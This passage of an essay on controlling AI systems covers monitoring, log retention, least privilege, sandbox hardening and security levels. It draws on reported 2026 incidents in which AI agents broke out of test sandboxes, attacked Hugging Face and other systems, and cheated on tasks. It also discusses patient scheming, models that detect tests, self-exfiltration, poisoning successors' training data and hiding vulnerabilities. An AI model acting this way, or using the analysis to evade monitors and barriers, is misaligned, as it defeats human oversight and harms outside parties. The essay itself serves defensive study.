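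Reviewers can also fail without scheming. A copy of the agent was trained on the same data in the same way, so it may find the agent's mistake reasonable for the same reasons. If Claude explains away signs that it is on the real internet, another copy of Claude might accept the explanation. In that case, the chance of missing a five-step plan would be closer to 20% than to 0.2%. A model from another company may have different blind spots, but the developer would have to show some of its most sensitive work to a competitor's product.

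### Keeping the records

Stored records let a developer find incidents it missed at the time. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that a review of old transcripts had found three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems.

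The review covered roughly 141,000 transcripts, according to the trade publication SecurityWeek, but it missed a separate batch. Anthropic found that batch in August while gathering material for METR, which was to investigate the incidents independently. The batch contained a fourth case, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system. Finding the case took seven months, which is a very long delay, but a company that deleted its transcripts after six months would probably never have found it. METR also has access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which should help it judge how unusual the models' behaviour was.

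In his 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky warned of an "AI Chernobyl" that nobody recognises as one. AI might help cause a disaster, and investigators might never discover its role if the company had deleted the relevant logs. The world would then learn nothing from the accident, and the developer would have no reason to withdraw or repair the system, which might still be in use elsewhere.

Customers have good reasons to want their logs deleted. People tell AI systems about their illnesses and marriages, and companies give them contracts and unreleased code. A promise to delete the logs protects customers who don't want the developer's staff to read this material, or who worry that thieves will target such a large store of private conversations.

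Karnofsky mentions Clio, Anthropic's system for tracking how people use its AI while preserving their privacy. Such a system can reveal patterns across many conversations, like a sudden rise in some kind of request. It is less useful for reconstructing what one agent did at a particular time, which accident investigators usually need to do. Another compromise is to keep only the transcripts that a monitor has flagged, but this deletes any that the monitor should have flagged but missed.

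The privacy argument against keeping records is much weaker inside the company. Test transcripts contain few customer secrets, and employees already expect their employer to log what happens on its systems. Anthropic found all four of its break-ins in test transcripts, and a developer could keep such records for years while still promising customers prompt deletion of theirs. This would not resolve Karnofsky's worry for AI that customers run, but it would cover training, testing and internal deployment, where an AI may have access to the developer's own systems.

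Outsiders sometimes find what a developer hasn't reported. Cullen O'Keefe and Winter's *Suspicious Minds* (2026) mentions that independent researchers discovered months later that OpenAI agents had attacked the software service RubyGems in May. The paper argues that progress in AI must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise it, because accountability depends on that ability. A developer's private logs help with accountability only if someone else can eventually see them.

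### What a clean record proves

It is tempting to reason that nobody has seen a system behave badly, so the system is safe. For that to follow, all of these would have to be true:

1. The monitor examined any bad behaviour that occurred.
2. The monitor would have recognised it.
3. The system behaved as it would have if it had thought nobody was watching.
4. If the system had harmful aims, it would have acted on them by now.
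5. The system will behave the same way in its future work.

Anthropic's January incident exposed a failure of monitoring coverage. The break-in by the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 went undetected until August because no review had covered the transcript that contained it.

Even with full coverage, a clean record is better evidence against frequent misbehaviour than against rare misbehaviour. A monitor that catches 72% of bad actions will miss a single one 28% of the time, but if its misses are independent, it will miss ten in a row only about three times in a million. But if an AI used a superhuman strategy that the monitor could not recognise at all, the monitor would never flag it, however often the AI used it.

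A system may also behave differently under observation than it otherwise would. OpenAI has said that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested (AIAIAI.FYI, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*, 2026). Such a model may give the answers that testers seem to want. Records of ordinary use are less affected by this problem than test results, but only if the model does not treat ordinary use as a possible test.

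A model may have harmful aims that it has not yet acted on, like Karnofsky's patient AI, which does nothing wrong until its moment comes. A clean record is evidence against impulsive misbehavior but not against this kind of patience. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 70% chance that its model means well, a 20% chance that it misbehaves on impulse and a 10% chance that it is a patient schemer. Suppose also that an impulsive model has a 5% chance of getting through six months without an incident, while the other two are certain to. After six clean months, the developer should put about 86% on the model meaning well, 1% on impulsiveness and 12% on patient scheming.

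The incident-free record has lowered the chance of misalignment from 30% to about 14%. But it has slightly raised the chance of a patient schemer, which now accounts for nearly all of the remaining risk. Another six months without an incident would barely change that risk.

Finally, the work an AI system does may change. In July 2026 OpenAI described an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. By monitoring a limited trial inside the company, OpenAI found unwanted behavior that its existing evaluations had not captured. It paused access and wrote new evaluations. Good results on shorter tasks had not predicted how the model would behave on longer ones.

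A clean record therefore supports keeping a system under its present constraints better than it supports loosening them.

### Monitoring in late 2026

In October, Rein and Kaufman reported for METR (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026) that a three-week exercise had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents as of July 21. OpenAI extended its coverage after that date, but Rein and Kaufman did not assess the changes. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had concentrated on internal deployment and frontier training runs and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. For models at least as capable as one it calls Sol, it now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations that involve tools. For Astra, a stronger model, it requires monitoring whenever the model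 uses tools.

A determined company can evidently improve its coverage within weeks by using more computing power. Sensitivity is harder to improve because it depends partly on the AI. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. The findings came from AISI's tests of unreleased frontier models. A developer could therefore examine a larger share of what its AIs do and still recognise less of what is wrong.

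After AI agents broke out of tests and reached real systems in the summer of 2026, developers quickly tightened restrictions. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, Verma (2026) argues that people cannot contain or control what they cannot see, and that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

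The first half of the argument fits the evidence well. Anthropic took seven months to find one break-in, and AISI's results suggest that detection will get harder unless developers act. The second half is too strong. An AI confined to a machine with no internet connection cannot reach a server in another country, whether or not anyone is watching. But somebody has to know that the connection is absent. In the summer's incidents, agents reached the internet from test environments that were meant to keep them away from real targets, and Anthropic learned of its own cases only by going back through the transcripts.

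## What restriction can take away

Restriction works even when nobody is watching, but it can stop an AI from doing its job. An AI without the password to a database can't steal records from it or use them to answer a customer's question.

Most restrictions limit access to networks, data or tools. An AI with no network connection cannot send anything out, and an AI with no customer records has none to leak. Combinations of access matter as much as each kind alone. An agent that can both read a company's secrets and send email is more dangerous than two agents that can each do only one of these, provided the two can't pass messages to each other.

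A developer can also limit an AI's computing power or running time. This helps against plans that take a lot of work, such as searching a large system for weaknesses, but does little to stop an AI from deleting a folder. Such a limit would also restrict useful work. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), models that run for a long time can solve difficult, open-ended problems, but their persistence gives them more opportunities to do something unwanted.

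Developers can also withhold information about the AI's own situation. An AI that doesn't know how its monitor works, which of its tasks are tests or where the company stores its weights will find it harder to plan around them. An AI that sorts invoices can do its job without this information, but one that helps build the monitor has to know how the monitor works, and developers want AI to help with safety research. Many developers also publish descriptions of their safeguards, which later models may read in training.

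Finally, a developer can leave out an ability by removing certain material from the training data, or try to train it away afterwards. Useful and dangerous abilities often overlap. For example, an AI that can find security holes to repair them can usually find them to exploit them too. Restoring an ability may also take another round of training, whereas an administrator can restore a permission in a minute.

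### Only what the task needs

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the computer security principle of *least privilege*, under which every program and user should have only the permissions needed to do the job. They compared it to the military's "need to know" rule. Least privilege limits the damage from errors and accidents as well as attacks. That makes it attractive for AI, because a developer can apply the same rule without knowing whether a system is scheming, acting impulsively or misreading its instructions.

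Following the rule requires knowing in advance what the job needs. Suppose a developer wants an AI to run a hundred experiments on the company's cluster (a large group of linked computers) to find which mixture of training data produces the best small model. Each experiment takes two hours, and its result determines what to try next.

With the least access, the AI only writes proposals. It sees the results of earlier runs and gives each new script to an engineer, who reads it and starts the run, on average six hours later. The AI can't start runs itself, so any harmful code has to get past the engineer. It could still write a subtly faulty script or recommend the wrong mixture, and the engineer will probably read the hundredth script less carefully than the first.

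With somewhat more access, the AI starts its own runs inside a *sandbox*, a closed-off virtual computer. It gets sixteen processors, a copy of the one dataset it is studying and a fixed set of software, but no internet connection. Its permissions expire when the project ends. If it needs anything else, such as more software, it asks an engineer and again waits six hours. A misaligned AI could waste processor time, falsify its results or look for a way out of the sandbox.

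An AI with a senior engineer's access can fix faults it finds in the company's training code, borrow idle processors and look things up online without asking permission. The same access would also let it tamper with the training of the next model, switch off logs or start unapproved copies of itself.

| Access | Time for 100 experiments if 10 need something extra | Time if 50 need something extra |
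|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | 33 days | 33 days |
| Sandbox | 11 days | 21 days |
| Senior engineer's access | 8 days | 8 days |

If only ten experiments in a hundred need permissions beyond the sandbox, the sandbox provides about nine-tenths of the time saving that full access would, while withholding the most dangerous permissions. If fifty do, it provides only half. Least privilege therefore sacrifices little of the time saving on routine work but much more on open-ended research, where nobody knows in advance what the AI will need. Unfortunately, open-ended research is also the work that developers have the most to gain from giving to AI.

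The developer could answer requests faster instead of widening access. If an engineer handled each request within half an hour, the harder set of experiments would take about nine days in the sandbox, hardly longer than with full access. The developer would have to pay someone to be available day and night, and that person would have to consider each request carefully even after approving the previous forty.

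### Limits on a released model

A developer can also tighten the limits on a model already in public use. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams, describes how a company can respond if it discovers a danger after release. The company can block some users or admit only approved ones, cap how often anyone may call the model, filter its outputs, remove a feature such as web browsing, or forbid certain uses. As a last resort, it can withdraw the model.

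Blocking users mainly addresses misuse and does little if the model itself is the problem. Removing features works in both cases. All of these responses require the company to keep the model on machines it controls. If it has published the weights, anyone who downloaded them still has a working copy.

Some restrictions now apply from the day of release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes programmes through which OpenAI reserves strong abilities in cyber defence and the life sciences for specialists it has vetted. The company then doesn't have to take those abilities away from people who have come to rely on them. Withdrawing a whole model can break products that other firms have built on it, so a developer can do this more easily if it has an older model ready to take over.

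### Why internal use is the hard case

A company that uses its own model is both its supplier and its customer, so it would lose access to any model it withdrew. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) cites a statement by Anthropic's chief executive that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. A company that relies on its model to that extent can't suspend it for two weeks without halting much of its own work.

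Internal systems also tend to have wider access and fewer safeguards. A public chatbot cannot change the developer's production systems. According to Kwon and Casper, an internal research system may be able to read private source code, write experimental code and launch training runs. Companies often use "helpful-only" versions in research, which comply with any request. They accept the risk because the users are employees. That is a sensible reason to worry less about misuse, but not about the model's own aims.

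A list of one agent's permissions can also understate what it can bring about. Some internal agents can call on other AI systems or change code that those systems depend on. An agent without internet access may be able to ask one that has it to go online on its behalf. Kwon and Casper conclude that no single checkpoint, such as reviewing outputs or holding periodic audits, captures the combined risk.

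*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) explains why companies would accept this. AI researchers do the scarcest and most valuable work in an AI company, and whoever automates that work first may pull further ahead of the rest. A scheming AI doing it could gain access and resources as part of its job. Stix and colleagues recommend giving staff access to internal systems according to need, perhaps with security clearance for the most capable ones. Limiting staff access can also restrict the AI, because an agent that works through an employee's account usually has that employee's permissions.

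Safety rules long focused on release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) pointed out that tests just before release come too late to catch misbehavior during training or internal use. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards before release for models with "High" capability in a dangerous field, but required them during development only at the next level, "Critical".

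After a small internal trial of its long-running model exposed unexpected failures, OpenAI restored access only in a limited form and gave users more visibility and control. Such a trial is also a restriction, and a company that skipped it would have met the same failures later with far more users. This supports internal use as a cautious stage before release, but not giving an internal model more access than the trial needs.

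### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's restrictions failed during internal tests of how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The main one was a research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI never intended to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were meant to work in sandboxes, cut off from the internet and from one another. Some tasks required installing software, so the agents could use a shared internal service to do that.

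The agents found weaknesses in the shared service and used them to reach one another and the internet. They then ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and gained credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also broke into a customer's application on Modal, another cloud platform, and eventually gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. According to OpenAI, the events did not affect its customers' data or its products.

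People had seen parts of this much earlier. An internal team noticed forbidden internet access in late May. Security staff opened an incident on July 5, after the agents' activity brought down the shared service. They made repairs and the tests resumed, but the response leaders didn't know how much the agents had been communicating. Hugging Face went public first, announcing on July 16 that it had detected an autonomous attack (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #78*, 2026). OpenAI's own alert came three days later, and its investigators connected the two events on July 20, more than seven weeks after the internal team's first observation.

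OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand and believed it would hold. It did not run its monitors for written reasoning on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate was made with hindsight and relies on a system improved since the incident, so it probably overstates how well monitoring would have worked. Still, a monitor with ordinary sensitivity would have had weeks of activity to examine.

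The agents escaped control, but OpenAI's investigation suggests that they were trying to pass the test, whereas Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026) reported the news in terms that suggest a bid for freedom. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and the ones that reasoned longest drove most of the activity.

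Once online, some agents read published material about the test and concluded that a correct answer would not be enough to pass. Most had already got the answer by cheating, and many kept attacking Hugging Face for days to satisfy a requirement that wasn't in OpenAI's version of the test. Better information might have stopped them sooner, so withholding information from an AI is not always the cautious choice. A limit on running time would have been more useful here. It would have prevented few solutions, since the models had never solved the tasks they spent the most time on, though such a test is meant to find out whether a model can do what no earlier one could.

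That purpose also explains part of the danger, because a developer that wants to know the most a model can do has reason to remove safeguards that might hold it back. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model attacks infrastructure during this test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the company added the instructions and surrounding software of its public ChatGPT product. Even that may not be enough when many agents are at work. If the rate fell from one bad run in ten to one in a thousand, 10,000 runs would still produce about ten bad ones. In July some agents recognised that the activity was wrong and refused to join in, but others carried on without them.

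The incident is also a lesson in applying least privilege. Granting the agents permission to install software was reasonable because their tasks required it. But the service behind that permission had its own internet access and was shared by many agents. Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 that any mechanism shared between users could let information pass between them. A developer judging a permission has to consider what else it makes possible, which these agents were very good at discovering.

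OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It concluded that, without sufficient safeguards, its models could now find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems, and that other companies' models would soon be able to do the same.

### Offline training and a faster stop

OpenAI's first new restrictions were blunt, stopping frontier models in its research clusters from running wherever they could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. The company soon restored a narrower way to execute code, then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. In mid-August, a significant number of jobs for its upcoming Astra model were still waiting, and the company reported great cost and delay. It moved safety and alignment work to new environments first. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and cut back *standing privileges*, permissions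 an account holds all the time instead of only while a task needs them.

In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* announced offline environments for training and testing frontier models. In November, the company described training without live internet access as the responsible approach. According to 日本時事新聞, a sandbox limits each model's permissions, a virtual machine separates its work from the host computer, and a boundary around the whole cluster blocks the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually test these barriers. If monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet, the system pages security staff and automatically stops the job.

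An offline model cannot practise on live websites, and any stored copy of the web gradually goes out of date. That is a loss for a product meant to search the web for its users. For most training tasks, though, a stored copy is probably good enough, and a failed experiment inside it harms nobody outside the company.

An event on September 20 shows why OpenAI also wanted a faster way to stop a model. An agent training on a search task managed to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the company took 2.5 hours to stop the job.

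OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system that should make this quicker. The system connects to every research job that uses a model, and it halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. Whenever a job requests more output, the system checks whether the job still has permission to run, and refuses the request if somebody has stopped the job. Researchers therefore don't need to build an off switch into their jobs. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the system temporarily stores earlier permission checks, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it.

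If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the models stop as well. This safeguard covers all frontier research jobs, and OpenAI is extending it to others, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026). Saltzer and Schroeder likewise recommended that a system refuse access unless there is a positive reason to grant it. The drawback is that a fault in one central system can halt frontier research.

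The 35 seconds begin only after a person or an automatic rule has decided to stop the job. In September, detection and the start of human review took 18 minutes, so most of the 2.5 hours came afterwards. A halt system removes the time spent carrying out the decision, but not the time people spend making it. Agents can also do a lot in 35 seconds. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on a single mathematical problem. If each took one action every ten seconds, they would take 35,000 actions before the halt took full effect. The system also could not stop a copy of the model on somebody else's computers, because that copy would run without requiring the system's permission.

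The strictest of these restrictions end before the model starts its most valuable work. When OpenAI moves a model from research to use by its staff, the model gains access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI regards this as a large change in risk. OpenAI first tests the model's alignment and requires a safety review, and it monitors everything the model does. But after the move, it relies less on isolation and more on alignment. OpenAI says it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm from models still in research. A patient, misaligned AI would have good reason to wait until staff start using it.

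## What hardening can fix

A restriction sets what an AI is allowed to access, and hardening makes that restriction hold when the AI or anyone else tries to get around it. For example, a developer might forbid an agent to use the internet, then harden that restriction by fixing the software flaws that would let the agent connect anyway.

Two sets of incidents from the summer of 2026 show why a developer needs both strong sandboxes and checks that they are set up correctly. OpenAI had cut its agents off from the internet, but they broke through and reached Hugging Face. In the three cases that Anthropic disclosed on July 30, the internet connection was already open, although Claude's instructions said that it had no internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to a mistake in another organisation's test environment. Checking the connection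 beforehand would have helped in those cases, but a stronger sandbox would not have.

### The developer's own systems

Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers of its less-safeguarded models to use a hardened sandbox and verify the sandbox's settings before every cyber evaluation. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts about the environment. An instruction still applies if the sandbox fails, but a stated fact that turns out to be false gives the model reason to doubt whether anything it sees is real.

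Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, and internal services must verify each other's identity before they communicate. Fewer accounts have standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. Most of this work began in early April, when the security team decided that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused work on most new features. But Anthropic overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties, which is where the July incidents came from.

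Staff practice matters as much as software. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling firms obtained a key that let them use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. One of the models was Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, until an outsider tipped off Anthropic, which contained it within 90 minutes. The contractors took no model weights, but an AI looking for human help could have used the same route.

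Training tasks need hardening too. If an AI can pass a task by cheating, training strengthens the cheating. During a month-long freeze that began in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production training for problems such as broken tasks and openings for cheating. In an experiment, it also deliberately trained a model on 80 environments with such openings. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. Training on 80 faulty environments is much heavier exposure than a model would get in an ordinary run, and Anthropic does not think cheating is the only cause of misalignment. But the result suggests that repairing training tasks can improve an AI's aims, not just limit its options as a firewall does.

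### RAND's five levels

The usual scale for a developer's security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND. They identified 38 ways to attack model weights, estimated which attackers could carry out each one, and defined five security levels by the strongest attacker a developer could probably keep out.

| Level | Attackers the developer can probably stop |
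|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The attackers in this table are people, so a misaligned AI doesn't fit neatly into it. An AI deployed internally has an insider's position, which suggests SL3, but its skills may be closer to a state agency's, and it can run as thousands of copies. A company that could keep out a foreign government might therefore still be vulnerable to an AI deployed inside it.

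Developers do not publicly state where they stand on this scale, so the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, had to estimate their levels. Anthropic has given only indirect indications. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the third version of the company's scaling policy requires protection against insiders and names SL4 in its recommendations for the industry. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It judged them tolerable for that model but not for much more capable ones.

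On November 30, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic, which he runs, had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees moved to safety-related work. Anthropic could extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). By postponing the model for this reason, Anthropic is saying that its security, however RAND would rate it, is not yet good enough for that model.

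Security Level 5, the top of the scale, is probably still far off. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is only a first revision of the requirements, which are meant to protect against attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to reach that level, which suggests he doesn't expect companies to get there by themselves.

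### Theft and tampering

RAND's levels measure how well a developer keeps something secret. They don't measure how well it keeps a system free of tampering, and a developer can do well at one and badly at the other.

Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes, and the developer lets no more than one gigabyte a day leave the cluster. Theft would be nearly hopeless, because smuggling out the weights would take more than five years even if the AI used the whole allowance. But a harmful change to the code that trains the next model might take up only a thousand bytes and would never have to leave the cluster, so the limit would do nothing to prevent it.

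Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* goes through the eight dangerous pathways in Anthropic's August risk report. In one, a model copies itself out and operates on its own. In others, it plants backdoors in code to help later models or poisons the data they will learn from. An AI that mainly wants its successors to share its aims could poison their training data and would not need to steal anything.

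To guard against tampering, a developer has to control who can change a system, have someone else check each change, and keep a clean copy to go back to. Anthropic now runs an automated review of changes to its infrastructure code before they take effect. These measures can work against secrecy, because each clean copy could be stolen and each extra reviewer learns the secrets. A developer that notices tampering can undo it by restoring a copy made before it happened, but it cannot undo the theft of model weights.

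Anthropic argues that it would catch a model copying itself out of the company's systems and limit the harm. Mowshowitz is unconvinced that the company can reliably stop this in future, and he sees no reason to presume that an escaped copy of its most capable internal model would do little damage. He seems right that the claim about limiting harm is the weaker one, because the developer controls its own machines but depends on other people's defences once a copy has escaped.

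The methods and know-how that make AI systems better, the subject of RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), are even harder to guard than weights. They are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and a short conversation can give one away. An AI that does research has many of them because it needs them for its work.

### The world outside

If an AI escapes, what it can achieve depends on how well everyone else has prepared. *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* lists better cybersecurity and biosecurity, resistance to manipulation by AI, protection for critical infrastructure, and plans for detecting and responding to a rogue AI. Carlsmith adds that if honest people and well-behaved AIs already do the profitable work and supply the useful information, a rogue AI will find it harder to gain wealth or influence by outcompeting them.

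These defences are useful even when nobody knows which AI is misaligned. A water company with good security is safer from any developer's rogue or stolen model, and from ordinary criminals. Similarly, firms that make DNA to order can screen what customers request, and hospitals can watch for unusual outbreaks, whatever their cause. To guard against manipulation, a bank can require staff to confirm unusual payments through a second channel, so that a persuasive message alone is not enough to get one approved.

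Developers have started to pay for some of this, mostly in cybersecurity. In October, Anthropic (2026) announced its Cyber Mission, which offers models and on-site engineers to the people who protect power grids, water systems and transport. OpenAI has called for similar help for hospitals, water utilities and local governments. But a hospital still has to find the staff and money to use any help a developer offers.

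Plans for responding to a rogue AI have to involve governments. Somebody has to recognise that a copy of a model is running on rented machines, have the authority to shut it down, and know whom to call if the machines are abroad. Amodei mentions steps by the White House to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline would speed up warnings, but both countries would still have to decide in advance who is responsible for shutting down which machines.

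### Finding flaws faster than fixing them

Most of the evidence on whether hardening can keep up comes from ordinary software. A company that owns its code, pays engineers to maintain it and can send updates directly to its customers is well placed to repair flaws quickly.

Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, usually lacks these advantages. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April to find flaws in important software with its Mythos model, and it publishes a ledger of the flaws it reports to open-source projects. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck has tracked the numbers, first in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) and then in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

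| | Early September | Early November |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Made public in the ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |

In about two months, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded 15 more fixes. The November ledger lists 217 fixed flaws and another 4,866 that Anthropic has reported to the software's maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

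Like the maintainers, the people who check the findings are behind, and four-fifths of the findings have not reached the ledger. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that people had checked only about 6,000 of the 29,000 candidates found by then, and that this checking is the bottleneck. Anthropic's new service sends scan results to projects that ask for them, which moves some of the checking to the maintainers. VulnCheck reports that curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, did not accept 19 of 34 published reports as vulnerabilities.

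The 217 probably undercounts Glasswing's repairs. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Anthropic also didn't update the ledger from May until about the start of September, so it may lag behind the repairs. But even with generous allowances for both, far more flaws have been found in open-source code than fixed.

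A fix also protects a system only once someone installs it. According to Brundage's *Operation Patchlight*, hospitals take an average of 491 days to apply critical security updates to their equipment. Attackers can study a published fix to learn what was wrong with the old version, so an unpatched system can be at greater risk in the months after the fix is released.

These figures are weaker evidence about a rogue AI than they seem. They cover widely used software, not the systems around any particular model. VulnCheck attributes 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and knows of attackers exploiting only two of them. But those two are only the cases that somebody noticed, among flaws that attackers had the time and motive to exploit. An AI with plenty of time might use flaws that criminals now ignore. The counts also omit unrecorded flaws, such as the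 previously unknown ones that OpenAI's agents used in July.

The number of flaws repaired is also a poor guide to how hard a barrier is to get through. Suppose a barrier has 100 flaws, any one of which would let an AI through, and the AI has an independent 20% chance of finding each. Repairing 90 of them still leaves the AI an 89% chance of getting through, while repairing 99 leaves it a 20% chance. Nearly all the benefit comes from the last few repairs, and the developer cannot know how many flaws remain.

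Several barriers in a row help much only if each has few flaws. If three barriers have nothing in common, an AI has a 0.8% chance of getting past all three when each has one flaw, and about a 71% chance when each has ten. A 0.8% chance is low enough to deter the modest calculator described earlier, but not the ambitious one, which needs only a 0.2% chance to make an attempt.

### Cheap labour from a suspect

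Optimists reply that repair is slow because skilled people are scarce, and that AI will soon do their work. On CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, models found under 20% at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Brockman, argues that the internet could become more secure than it has ever been if companies act decisively now. His company sells the AI that would do this work, but the argument has merit because a developer can read all its own code, has permission to change it, and can use its strongest model before any outsider has access.

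The developer also benefits from searching for flaws with the same model it worries about. If a copy of the model searches the sandbox first and the developer repairs everything it reports, the remaining flaws will mostly be ones this model tends to miss, which are the flaws that matter least in the example above.

Finding flaws is only part of the work. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes findings waiting to be investigated, duplicates that hide urgent cases, flaws with no clear owner, and fixes that nobody verifies. OpenAI proposes using agents to speed up each step of this work. But it reports that in its own open-source repair project, engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits reviewed every security issue by hand before a maintainer saw it, because the models still raised many false alarms.

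AI-written repairs can also fail to fix the flaw. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious and complicated flaws. They counted a repair as successful if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and did not wrongly change what the program did. Few repairs passed. The models often blocked only some of the exploits, or added code that satisfied the tests without removing the cause. Six hard cases can't show how models do on ordinary flaws, and developers have released stronger models since. But a patch that passes its tests without fixing the flaw is dangerous even if such patches are rare, because people stop looking for the flaw.

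Those models were probably doing their best, but Carlsmith objects that an AI helping to harden a system might leave vulnerabilities on purpose. An AI that found 100 flaws and reported 99 would look like an excellent worker while keeping the only one it needed. A similar doubt applies to AI reviewers, but how much it matters depends on the job.

If an AI searching for flaws conceals one, the system is no weaker than before, though people may trust the system more than they should. The developer can also give the same code to several different models, and only one of them needs to report the flaw honestly. Using an AI to write repairs is riskier, because any patch could introduce a weakness and a single bad one is enough to compromise the system. So a developer with doubts about its AI should use it freely to look for flaws and much more cautiously to fix them.

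Formal verification lets a developer accept code from an AI it doesn't trust. The AI writes a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires, and a small, separate program checks the proof. If the checker is sound, any proof it accepts is valid, whatever the AI's motives. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reports that language models are making this feasible on a much larger scale. People still have to write the right specification. A proof that a sandbox never opens a network connection does not rule out a shared service opening one on the sandbox's behalf.

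### When nobody breaks in

The obvious way to test hardening is to have someone attack the hardened system. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but Carlsmith counts a failed attack as good evidence of security only under two conditions. First, the tester must be about as capable as the AI the developer is worried about and must really be trying. Second, the test setting must be safe enough to attack while resembling the real one in every respect that affects security.

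Automated testers are becoming capable enough for some purposes. By October 2026, Anthropic had built a system that at least matched the combined results of everyone in its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses (Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*). That system tested filters against biological misuse rather than barriers around a rogue AI. Anthropic also has its models look for ways out of their own sandboxes. It advises outside testers to let the model try at length before an evaluation, without internet access and under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. The model should stop and report if it succeeds. Using the model itself as the tester meets the capability requirement about as well as anything could, at least until the next model arrives.

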